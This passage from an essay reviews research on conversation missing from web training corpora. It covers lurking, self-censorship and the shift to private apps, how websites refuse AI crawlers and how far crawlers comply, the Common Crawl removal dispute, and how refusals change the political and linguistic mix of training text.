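People who only read, known as lurkers, leave almost nothing for researchers to study. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) addressed this by surveying people before they could post. They recruited 520 American Reddit users, assigned them at random to six new private communities and posted 20 political issues for them to discuss over four weeks.

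Participation was very unequal even there. Participants wrote 5,819 comments. One person wrote 114 of them, and 189 people wrote none. Some of the 189 had ignored the study after joining, so the researchers left them out of the analysis of lurkers. Lurkers were more likely than others to find the discussions toxic, disrespectful and unconstructive. Among people who commented, those who found the discussions toxic wrote more comments.

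These seemingly contradictory results make sense if people drop out in order of how much hostility bothers them. Those who mind it most never start, which leaves writers who notice it and carry on, or even enjoy it. Heavy tweeters fit this description, since in Pew's survey they were about twice as likely as light tweeters to have experienced harassment on the site, yet less likely to call its tone a major problem. Another possible explanation is that people who write more get into more arguments and then rate the discussion as more toxic.

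The groups weren't especially nasty. Software that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the comments an average of 0.11, though a group's rating correlated only weakly (0.15) with how toxic its members felt it to be. A reminder to stay civil had no detectable effect on who took part. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment made participation somewhat more equal. These results give some support to the idea behind Strickler's dark forest, that the people who tolerate hostility least are the first to fall silent, and suggest that closing a space to outsiders doesn't bring those people back.

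### Posts that people write and abandon

For 17 days in July 2012, Facebook measured how often 3.9 million American and British users started writing something but didn't post it. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) counted an instance of "last-minute self-censorship" whenever a user typed at least five characters and didn't post them within ten minutes. Facebook received a record of each instance, but not the text.

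In those 17 days, 71 percent of users abandoned at least one post or comment, and users dropped 33 percent of the posts they began and 13 percent of the comments. Das and Kramer think these rates are probably too high. A user who went to answer the door and posted eleven minutes later, for example, counted as a self-censor. The paper cites an earlier diary study in which 18 Facebook users explained why they had held back. Some wanted to avoid arguing or giving offence, but others thought the post was boring or couldn't be bothered to type it on a phone. The 71 percent figure therefore shows that people often reconsider, but not how many opinions went unposted.

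For *Political talk on mobile instant messaging services*, Valeriani and Vaccari (2018) surveyed 1,750 internet users in each of Germany, Italy and the UK in late 2015. Between 21 and 27 percent of social media users in each country said that in the previous six months they had held back political content for fear of offending someone or compromising themselves.

People who censored themselves on social media were more likely to talk politics in messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The predicted chance of discussing politics there was 34 percent for an otherwise average respondent who self-censored and 22 percent for one who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much people discussed politics on social media and face to face, so a general tendency to talk about politics doesn't fully explain it.

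A comparison within Germany makes the result more convincing. Valeriani and Vaccari expected the link to be stronger in the former East, where the secret police spied on private life until 1989 and people learned to distrust public talk. Among average respondents who censored themselves on social media, the predicted chance of sending political messages in an app was 33 percent in the West and 56 percent in the East. East Germans who did not censor themselves were less likely than similar West Germans to send such messages, so the apps weren't simply more popular for politics in the East. For two-way discussion, the difference between East and West was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

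This survey is the best evidence in this section that caution keeps some political talk out of public view, but it has clear limits. Each person answered once, so the survey can't show that anyone moved from Facebook to WhatsApp. In each country, only about a third of the people who discussed politics in the apps kept it off social media. Above all, the researchers asked whether people talked about politics, not what they said.

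People with strong political views also talk in private, so the missing conversation is not simply the voice of a moderate majority. Törnberg found that the angriest partisans post the most in public, but Valeriani and Vaccari found that people at the ends of the left–right scale were also more likely than centrists to send political messages in private apps (a predicted chance of 30 percent against 23 percent). People with strong views may simply talk more everywhere. If so, adding private messages to a corpus would bring in both cautious and extreme people, and the average opinion might hardly change.

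### When people say what they don't believe

Pretending to agree, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, distorts the record more than silence does, because it adds a false view as well as hiding a real one. Suppose that 60 of 100 forum members support a policy and 40 oppose it. If 20 of the opponents stay silent, 60 of the 80 visible opinions are favourable, or 75 percent. If those 20 instead claim to support the policy, the figure is 80 percent. The forum then has as many posts as it would if everyone were honest, so no count of missing text could reveal the problem.

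In Kuran's theory, as Oswald and colleagues summarise it, speakers weigh their material interest in an issue, the effect on their reputation and their need to feel honest. A single post almost never changes a policy, so people in an online discussion mostly weigh reputation against honesty. They should then misrepresent their views most when disapproval would hurt them and they don't care much about the subject. That would make casual agreement in public text less trustworthy than a view someone defends despite disapproval.

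Measuring falsification is hard because people who hide an opinion from their neighbours may hide it from a pollster too. One way around this is a list experiment, in which researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half those four plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many each person agrees with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted it. If only 30 percent agree when asked openly, the gap is 10 points. The method needs large samples because the four harmless statements add a lot of noise.

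Neither Das and Kramer nor Valeriani and Vaccari used this method, so their results show that people hold back but not how far public and private opinion differ. An older Pew survey has the same limit. Its researchers asked 1,801 adults whether they would discuss a controversial public issue online and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Even on Social Media, People Keep Quiet About Opposing Views*, found that social media had not become the refuge for minority opinions that some had hoped for. Political scientists call this reluctance the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet and so make their side look even smaller. In the private Reddit groups, however, among people who commented at all, those who saw a wide gap between their own views and the group's wrote more comments than others.

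### Whether people are more candid in private

Much of the worry about closed channels is based on the assumption that people say what they really think there. The German evidence fits this assumption, since the people with the most reason to fear an audience favoured the apps. Das and Kramer also found that people who sent more private messages abandoned slightly fewer comments.

Their other results point the opposite way. Users abandoned 38 percent of the posts they began writing to Facebook groups, compared with 34 percent of status updates and 25 percent of posts on a friend's page. People who belonged to more groups, or who sorted their friends into lists to choose an audience, also held back more. Das and Kramer attribute the higher rate in groups to their narrower purpose, which makes fewer remarks seem relevant. Someone could plausibly drop a joke in a cycling group for that reason,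 without being insincere. Still, a smaller and better-defined audience doesn't automatically make people speak more freely.

Private groups can also press their members to agree. Oswald and colleagues note that some theories of discussion among like-minded people predict more honest expression, while others predict more conformity. The groups they studied were mostly liberal, and some participants said the sophistication of the discussion intimidated them. Williams described members of the technology investors' group chats as reaching the same conclusions together. They may have persuaded one another in frank debate or merely conformed, and an outsider who obtained the messages might not be able to tell which.

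"Private" can mean that few people can read a message or that its readers don't know who wrote it. A WhatsApp group for the parents of one school class has perhaps thirty readers, but they all know the writer and will meet her at the school gate. The parenting forum had thousands of possible readers who knew her only by a username. If people stay quiet to protect their reputations, the forum was the safer place to admit that her son was failing or that she regretted her own degree. *Discovering the Context of People With Disabilities*, which analysed Reddit posts, notes that people there are likely to discuss problems they don't feel comfortable discussing face to face. This is thin support because the paper makes the comment in passing and relies on earlier research for it. Anonymity also makes it easier to invent a story.

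The distinction affects what a corpus loses. When a politician moves from X to a small Signal group, the talk that leaves the public record is probably franker than what stays. When a mother moves from an anonymous forum to the class WhatsApp group, the corpus may instead lose posts that were more candid than what she writes in the group. To find out how common each case is, researchers would have to compare what the same people write under their own names, under a username and in a closed group, which none of the studies above did.

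## How websites shut out training crawlers

Conversations can stay public and still drop out of the training data because the site hosting them has turned crawlers away. The site's owner makes that choice, and members may never hear of it. The barriers range from a sentence in the terms of service to requiring a password. The weaker ones work only if the company running the crawler chooses to cooperate.

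### Terms of service and robots.txt

The weakest barrier is a clause in a site's terms of service that forbids crawling or AI training. A site can make its terms specific, for example by allowing academic use but not commercial use. But crawlers generally ignore them, so the clause stops only a company that reads it and decides to comply. The site's owner can sue a company that doesn't comply, but first has to find out what the company collected.

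A robots.txt file puts the refusal in a form that a program can read. This one admits OpenAI's search crawler and refuses its training crawler:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that large AI companies now publish separate crawler names for search and training, so an owner can in principle appear in AI search results without supplying training text. But the example doesn't mention CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, which would go on collecting the pages, and OpenAI could then download them from the archive.

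Owners therefore have to know every crawler's name and keep up as the names change. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) found that 4.5 percent of the websites it examined refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", two names that Anthropic said it did not use, but did not refuse its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Owners who want to keep their pages out of Google's Gemini models can refuse Google-Extended, but that name has no crawler of its own. Googlebot still fetches the pages for search, and the line in robots.txt only governs what Google may do with the copies.

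### How much text the refusals cover

Longpre and colleagues studied the websites behind three corpora made from Common Crawl, including C4, the best known. They sampled about 4,000 of the largest sources and 10,000 others at random, then used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms from 2016 to April 2024. In the last year, the share of C4's tokens from sites with full robots.txt restrictions rose from about 1 percent to about 5 percent. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share reached 28 percent. Terms of service restricted an estimated 45 percent of C4, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

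The 28 percent figure includes any site that refused at least one of the crawlers on the researchers' list. Sites that refused OpenAI supplied 26 percent of the tokens from C4's largest sources, compared with 13 percent for sites that refused Common Crawl and 4 percent for sites that refused Meta. A developer who relied on Common Crawl and obeyed every refusal of its crawler would have lost about half as many tokens as the 28 percent figure suggests.

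Later researchers have counted sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites. Tobitt (2026) reported a count by the PR platform Buzzstream in the Press Gazette article *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training*. Mehri and colleagues sampled the websites of young software and finance companies. The table gives the share of each sample that blocks CCBot, because blocking that crawler matters most to open corpora.

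| Sample | Date | Refuse CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| C4's largest sources, by tokens (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | 13% |
| Top million websites (*Web Crawler Restrictions*) | August–September 2025 | 9.5% |
| 50 biggest UK and US news sites (Tobitt) | January 2026 | 82% |
| 569 startup websites (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 2% |

These samples differ too much to show a trend, but they show that the share of sites refusing AI crawlers depends heavily on the kind of site. The news figures come closest to a comparison over time. In February 2024, 61 of 106 large UK and US news sites (58 percent) refused at least one AI crawler. By January 2026, 79 percent of almost 100 such sites refused at least one training crawler.

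Elsewhere, the spread of refusals seems to have slowed. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, followed 40,455 consistently popular sites and found that refusals surged after OpenAI announced the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in 2023, then rose slowly. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites withdrew their refusal of GPTBot, many because their owners had signed a licence with OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues had forecast that sites would fully refuse crawlers access to another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens by April 2025. Counts of sites can't show whether that happened, because one large forum may hold more text than thousands of company home pages.

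### Which crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt keeps text out of a corpus only if the crawler obeys it. To measure compliance, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks. The first version allowed almost everything. The second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third allowed most bots into only one part of the site, and the last disallowed most of them entirely. Averaged over types of bot, compliance was 62 percent with the delay, 31 percent with the partial refusal and 26 percent with the full one.

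Bots on average obey strict rules less than lenient ones, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but the main training crawlers do not follow this pattern. GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed the full refusal completely, while Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, almost never did. Much of the low average comes from obscure bots and from automated browsers that don't identify their operators. Only 31 percent of GPTBot's requests complied with the partial refusal. Refusing crawlers access to one board of a forum may therefore protect that board less reliably than refusing them the whole site, although this evidence comes from a single website.

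Liu and colleagues got similar results from two test sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers. Nine crawlers visited over six months and seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. Bytespider read the file and took the pages anyway. Crawlers that fetch pages in response to a chatbot user's question complied much less often when outside developers ran them. Of 23 that worked for apps in ChatGPT's store, 20 never checked robots.txt. Liu and colleagues add that text fetched this way can still end up in training data if the chatbot's owner trains on logs of user sessions.

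So the best-known companies mostly keep their promises when their crawlers use their own names, but neither experiment can show how much text developers get by other means. Chowdhury's *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare published evidence that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had refused its crawler. Developers can also buy text that others have scraped. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of acting as a "dealer" in scraped news for AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If the accusation is true, a company could obey every robots.txt file and still train on pages that those files close to its crawler.

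### Blocking crawlers at the network

A site owner who doesn't trust crawlers to obey instructions can refuse to send them the page. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, inspects each request and answers a suspected crawler with an error or a puzzle. This works whether or not the crawler's operator agrees, but the filter has to recognise the crawler by its name, network address or behaviour, so a scraper that passes for an ordinary visitor still gets the text.

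Liu and colleagues tested whether websites block crawlers by name. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites under an ordinary browser's name and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. About 14 percent of the sites blocked the visits made under the crawlers' names. Only 2 percent of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so researchers who count robots.txt refusals miss many sites that block crawlers.

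Training crawlers may soon miss more pages. In October 2024, fewer than 6 percent of the large Cloudflare customers that Liu and colleagues could classify had turned on its option to block AI crawlers. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) then announced that, for domains that join from 15 September 2026, the company will block training crawlers by default on pages that carry advertisements. Owners can change the setting. Cloudflare handles more than a fifth of the web, according to Chowdhury. If the parenting forum from the first section carries advertisements and joins Cloudflare after that date, its pages with advertisements will be closed to training crawlers even if neither its owner nor its members chose to block them.

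Network blocks also can't separate search from training when one crawler collects pages for both, so an owner who blocks Googlebot to avoid AI training also removes the site from Google's search results. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, a customer who blocks training also blocks crawlers that combine it with search. To stay in Google's results and opt out of Gemini training, an owner still needs the line in robots.txt, which Google follows voluntarily.

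### Charging for access

Some site owners would rather sell access to their text than block crawlers. Many platforms offer an API, an interface through which programs can request posts in bulk, and can set a price and conditions for using it. Cloudflare has been testing a similar system for ordinary web pages since July 2025. A site that charges for crawling returns the code 402, "Payment Required", and the crawler's operator either pays or doesn't get the page. The system works only if crawlers identify themselves and the network blocks those that won't pay.

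Charging crawlers for each page keeps out poorly funded organizations more than rich ones. Chowdhury's proposal for a new kind of permissions file includes a sample price of $0.002 for each page that a training crawler requests. If every site charged that much, an archive the size of Common Crawl's latest, with 2.2 billion pages, would cost about $4.4 million. A large AI company could easily pay that every month. Common Crawl probably couldn't, because it gives its archive away and has relied mainly on one family foundation for funding.

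### Logins, paywalls and people who withdraw

A login wall is the strongest of these barriers, because the server withholds the page until the visitor signs in. It stops every crawler that doesn't sign in, including Common Crawl's, whether or not the crawler obeys robots.txt. It can't stop someone who registers an account and copies the pages. Paywalls vary. Some withhold the article from anyone who hasn't paid, but others send the full text to every browser and hide it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run the script gets the whole article.

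Logins also keep out people a site wants to reach. Libraries, archives and museums surveyed by the GLAM-E Lab worried that training crawlers would keep driving up the cost of putting collections online. They were still reluctant to require logins, partly because their purpose is to make those collections easy to see. A public forum that required logins would have a similar problem, since someone who can now find it through a search engine would reach a sign-in page instead.

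Individual writers sometimes restrict access to their own work. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit behind the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, tells writers in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that they may want to limit their stories to registered users, but warns that this won't block every scraper. It doesn't say how many writers have done so.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 visual artists and found that 83 percent had taken some action over AI-generated art. Common responses included posting less work and leaving platforms that offered little protection from crawlers. The researchers recruited through artists' own networks, which probably drew in the most worried artists. Most participants also earn money from what they post. People who give free advice about leaving school have less to lose and may not react the same way.

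The number of sites that refuse crawlers is also a poor measure of how many people object to them. About 59 percent of the artists had never heard of robots.txt. Liu and colleagues also looked at a separate group of artists' websites, including 293 hosted by Squarespace, which offers a single button for refusing AI crawlers. Only 17 percent of those 293 sites had used it. People who post on a forum or social network have no such button, because only the site's owner can edit robots.txt.

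### Why archives and researchers are shut out too

Website owners use robots.txt to allow or refuse crawlers by name, but they can tell little from a name about how the text will be used. CCBot gathers pages for linguists and security researchers as well as AI companies, and academics have cited its archive in more than 10,000 papers. An owner who wants to help the linguists but not the companies can't specify that in robots.txt. Some owners stop listing names and use an asterisk to refuse every crawler they haven't expressly allowed.

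Longpre and colleagues found that, of the sites that refused at least one other organisation on their list, 83 percent also refused Common Crawl and 32 percent also refused the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. A rich developer can respond by negotiating a licence, but a university group that depends on free archives usually can't.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is drafting a vocabulary that would let website owners allow crawling for search but refuse it for training, without naming each crawler. The group's charter rules out enforcement, so this too would depend on crawler operators choosing to comply.

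### The dispute over Common Crawl

Publishers now object to the material Common Crawl already holds as well as to its future collection. The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove Times articles, and that November a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied, according to PPC Land. Two years later, PPC Land recounts, The Atlantic reported that many of the articles were still in the archive and that it held millions of paywalled news articles.

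Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, replied that the organization can't edit a crawl's files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl therefore leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. If a site sends the full article and hides it with a script, Common Crawl can collect paid journalism without going behind a paywall, which Skrenta maintains its crawler never does. Skrenta largely concedes the publishers' point about removal, since the old files still contain the articles. He says that nobody at Common Crawl ever called removal instant or complete, but a publisher told that an archive complies with removal requests will reasonably expect its articles to be gone.

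In September 2025 Common Crawl began publishing a registry of the legal opt-out requests it received, to alert people who use its archive (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry doesn't prevent anyone from training on the listed sites. In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group, demanded further action from Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). It wanted Common Crawl to delete articles on request and to ban AI uses in its terms (News/Media Alliance, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*).

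A second trade group, Digital Content Next, went further in June with a letter telling Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had. The group alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was following publishers' instructions and only much later said that technical costs had prevented it (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). It also argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so crawlers should need permission before collecting anything. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter but has backed the work on standards for stating preferences, which would leave it to owners to refuse. Common Crawl has continued to publish new archives.

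The deletion the publishers want would go further than any of the barriers above, because it would remove text that Common Crawl has already collected. Historians and linguists would lose access to that text along with AI companies, but developers who downloaded the old files years ago would still have their copies.

### Old text stays after a site closes

Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* explains that blocking CCBot stops future collection, but anyone can still download a site's older pages from the archive unless they are deleted. C4's developers built it from a single crawl in April 2019, so it lost no text when sites that supplied 5 percent of its tokens began refusing crawlers four years later. The percentages in *Consent in Crisis* describe what a new crawl of the same sites would miss if it obeyed their restrictions.

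A corpus can therefore include a site's older posts but lack those written after the site blocked the crawler. Suppose the parenting forum opened in 2012 and began refusing CCBot in January 2024. A developer who combines all of Common Crawl's archives may still have twelve years of its threads, but will have nothing from parents who asked in 2026 whether an office apprenticeship is still worth taking when AI can do much of the work. A model trained on those archives would learn from the forum how parents talked about leaving school before that question came up.

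Removing duplicates doesn't correct for this. The Olmo team keeps the newest copy of each page, which for this forum would date from 2023 or earlier. FineWeb's repeated copies of old threads would give the forum's past even more weight. Longpre and colleagues warn that refusals will bias training data towards older text. In a corpus built from more than a decade of crawls, the loss is probably small in the first year after a site blocks crawlers and grows each year after that.

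## What the web crawl now contains

Every archive that Common Crawl published between April and November 2026 holds between 2.1 and 2.2 billion pages. That total mainly reflects how much Common Crawl chooses to fetch, so it is a poor guide to how much the open web has lost to logins, group chats and refusals. The crawler ranks known addresses by how closely links connect them to the centre of the web, limits how many pages it takes from each site and works through the list. If a parenting forum blocks the crawler, it can fetch shop listings instead, and the archive stays the same size.

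### The same number of pages, a different mix

Common Crawl's yearly statistics on domain endings show how far the mix can move. The table gives each ending's share of all crawled pages.

| Domain ending | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .uk | 2.38% | 1.75% | 0.77% | 2.09% |
| .br (Brazil) | 1.40% | 1.05% | 0.49% | 1.41% |
| .au (Australia) | 1.05% | 0.80% | 0.41% | 1.05% |
| .com | 44.33% | 45.38% | 46.53% | 43.65% |

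The shares of pages from British, Brazilian and Australian sites fell by more than half together and recovered together a year later. The most likely cause is a change in the crawling, though Common Crawl gives no reason. Website owners in all three countries surely did not take down that many pages and then put them back. A developer who used only the 2023 archives would have had a third of the usual share of .uk pages and could not have detected the shortfall from the page total.

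In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, three Common Crawl engineers tried to work out what their crawler misses (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026). They model the web as a pool of addresses from which each crawl draws a random share c. Between one crawl and the next, a share α of the addresses survives and new ones replace the rest. A share c·αᵗ of the addresses in one crawl should therefore turn up again t crawls later, and comparing many pairs of crawls gives estimates of both c and α. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) applied this method to a separate archive of German university websites in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*. They estimated that each crawl captured about 46 percent of the pages it could have reached and that 27 percent of addresses disappeared every year. Two of those crawls a year apart would have about a third of their addresses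 in common (0.46 × 0.73).

Common Crawl's own archives don't fit a single pair of numbers. Paris and colleagues get a better fit by dividing the web into a core that the crawler fetches every time and a shell that it only samples. If the core is a share κ of the web and the crawler reaches a share c of the shell, the core's share of each crawl is

κ / (κ + (1 − κ)·c).

If the core were 20 percent of the web (κ) and a crawl captured all of it but only 25 percent of the shell (c), both invented values, the core would make up half of the crawl. An obscure forum is probably in the shell, so any one archive may miss it, but a developer who combines many archives is more likely to include it. Filtering can't recover missed pages, because it only selects from those the crawler fetched.

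### Which sites refuse

Some kinds of website refuse crawlers much more often than others, which could also change the mix. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, covers the million most popular websites. In September 2025, 10.6 percent of these sites fully refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. The rate was 25.2 percent among the top thousand. It was above 14 percent for news and entertainment sites, 9.0 percent for education and 4.0 percent for shopping. Of the million sites, 4.0 percent refused Google's search crawler, so some of the sites that refuse GPTBot may refuse all crawlers.

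The differences are largest within news. The table covers 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated for political leaning and factual accuracy.

| Rating | Refuse GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar divide. Of the sites that had a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Fewer misinformation sites have the file, so the figures across all working sites are about 58 and 7 percent. The gap has widened since September 2023, when only 23 percent of the reputable sites refused an AI crawler. The misinformation sites stayed below 10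 percent throughout.

Both studies rely on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so they are not fully independent. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also limited their reputable group to outlets with high accuracy ratings and at most a slight political lean, and left out everything between that group and the misinformation sites. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, and popular sites refuse crawlers more often regardless of what they publish.

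The gap was much narrower in tests of which sites actually blocked crawlers. About 17 percent of reputable sites and 10 percent of misinformation sites blocked visits under two names associated with Anthropic, so misinformation sites may be less open than their robots.txt files suggest.

### Whether the training text has become more partisan

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025. To classify sites other than news outlets, they used scores from an older study that linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records. The scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to 1 for a site that only Republicans shared, with 0 for a site that both shared equally. They call a site "hyperpartisan" if its score is −0.5 or lower, or 0.5 or higher.

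Among roughly 15,200 sites with scores, 18.5 percent of balanced sites refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of hyperpartisan left sites and 7.0 percent of hyperpartisan right sites. The pattern was similar for Common Crawl's crawler, although balanced and partisan sites had refused it about equally often in September 2022.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb tokens from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent between 2020 and 2025, but they don't infer a cause. They also don't say what the percentages are a share of. It is presumably the text from sites with scores, since 15,200 sites are unlikely to supply that much of the whole corpus.

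A rough calculation suggests that refusals are common enough to matter. Of every 100 tokens from 2020, 27.7 came from partisan sites and 72.3 from balanced ones. If each group withdrew text at the rates above, 25.7 and 58.9 tokens would remain, making the partisan share 30.4 percent, close to what the researchers found. This assumes that sites that refuse crawlers publish as much as those that don't, and that they refuse Common Crawl as often as OpenAI. The share might instead have risen because balanced sites published less, or because the crawler changed how it collected pages, as it probably did with .uk pages.

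A site with a partisan audience doesn't necessarily publish partisan text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for pairs of words that share a sentence unusually often on hyperpartisan sites. On the left these include "Climate" with "Change" and "Women" with "Abortion", but also "Student" with "Yale" and "Grants" with "NIH", the US government's medical research agency. Universities and research bodies apparently count as hyperpartisan because Democrats share their pages. On the right, the pairs include "Pro" with "Life" and "Jesus" with "God". Some of the added text may therefore be lecture notices and sermons rather than political argument. But the two sides do write differently about immigrants, pairing "Immigrant" with "Detention" on the left and with "Illegal" on the right.

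The audience-based figure has the clearest definition of the paper's measures, and it shows a modest change. The paper's other figures can't safely be combined with it. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025. The same passage reports that hyperpartisan right content rose from 19.3 to 24.8 percent and hyperpartisan left content from 18.9 to 22.4 percent. Together these shares far exceed 31.0 percent, so they must use a different definition or a different total, which the paper doesn't explain. Its discussion section compares the periods before and after 2023 and gives increases of 54.6 percent for the left and 43.5 percent for the right, and a fall of 11.3 percent for balanced sites. The results section doesn't show where these come from.

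In samples from each FineWeb release, the share of tokens that passed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's threshold for educational content rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since. The share rose even though more than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl. Other educational pages have evidently replaced them. Some may be explanations written by chatbots, which could well score highly, but the study didn't test for that.

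### What models lose when refusing sites are gone

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) tests whether the missing text matters to a model by comparing FineWeb-Edu with a version without the sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The filtered version had 8 percent fewer tokens, with a smaller share of news articles and science and technology pages and a larger share of personal blogs. The researchers trained one model on 100 billion tokens of each version. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards.

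Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent, and the model trained without the sites that refuse crawlers averaged 42.8 percent. The second model scored higher overall because of a single test, and it averaged 0.3 points lower on the other nine. Both differences are too small to mean anything. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, which held about another 4 percent of the tokens, resulted in an average of 42.6 percent.

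The losses were in narrower kinds of knowledge. The model trained without sites that refuse crawlers did worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it. Medicine was the only specialist field with a consistent loss. The researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and added medical sites that refuse crawlers to the last stage of its training. Its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions from biomedical papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on claims about public health and science. The gain on biomedical questions did not appear in a much shorter training run. Adding mathematics and science sites that refuse crawlers made no clear difference in either run.

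News probably mattered so little because other sites report the same events or republish the articles. Before the removal, 0.35 percent of documents shared a passage of 50 words with a New York Times page, and 0.27 percent still did afterwards, often because another site had republished the article. Matches with Stack Exchange fell further, from 0.54 to 0.35 percent, and those that remained were mostly references to other websites, not copies of its threads. Conversation may therefore be harder to replace than journalism, since other sites rarely republish it.

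Fan and colleagues tested models' factual knowledge, not their values. A model can learn a fact from any surviving copy, but the balance of opinion in a corpus depends on how many people on each side still appear in it. FineWeb-Edu is also poorly suited to measuring the effects of lost conversation, because its classifier favours text that reads like teaching and had already removed much of the casual talk.

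### Chinese, where much conversation is in apps

The Chinese-language web gives some idea of what a crawl looks like when much everyday conversation happens elsewhere. The messaging app WeChat and the video app Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, according to The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026).

China has nearly a fifth of the world's internet users. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 5.19 percent of Common Crawl's text and English 45.14 percent. Estimates of the Chinese-language share of websites vary widely. Li Yuan's 2024 New York Times column *As China’s Internet Disappears, ‘We Lose Parts of Our Collective Memory’* cites a survey company's figure of 1.3 percent, down from 4.3 percent in 2013, while *What languages does the web speak?*, by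 the data company Dataprovider, gives roughly 10 percent. All of these figures are well below China's share of internet users. But Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for the Chinese share of the crawl, which can't show whether that share fell as people took up apps.

Much of the Chinese text in the crawl is spam. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1 percent of the Chinese text in the February crawl of each year from 2021 to 2026. They used this text to train a tokenizer, a program that joins characters into longer tokens when they often occur together, and classified the tokens with the help of web searches. Advertising for pornography, gambling, games and online video, together with meaningless fragments, made up 35 percent of the tokens in 2021, 63 percent in 2023, 38 percent in 2025 and 80 percent in 2026.

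These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, which overrepresents the stock phrases of spam because most ordinary Chinese words have one or two. The sharp swings may also reflect which sites the crawler visited. Developers can remove most of the spam, which made up less than 1 percent of five carefully cleaned Chinese corpora, but cleaning can't add conversations that the crawler never reached.

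Official text also makes up a noticeable part of the crawl. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from web crawls, with articles that the state had scripted or published in a Communist Party study app. About 1.6 percent of the documents were close matches, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24 percent of the documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee) matched.

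*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) lists closed platforms as only one cause of the poor supply of Chinese text, along with deleted posts, self-censorship, propaganda and the blocking of Wikipedia. Those other causes would not apply to an English-speaking country where parents had moved to WhatsApp, so the Chinese case is limited evidence for the effect of closed apps alone. It is better evidence for a narrower claim, that the amount of text in a crawl is a poor measure of how much conversation it contains. Each monthly crawl contains about a terabyte of Chinese text, and a large part of it is not people talking to one another.

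### How much of the web AI now writes

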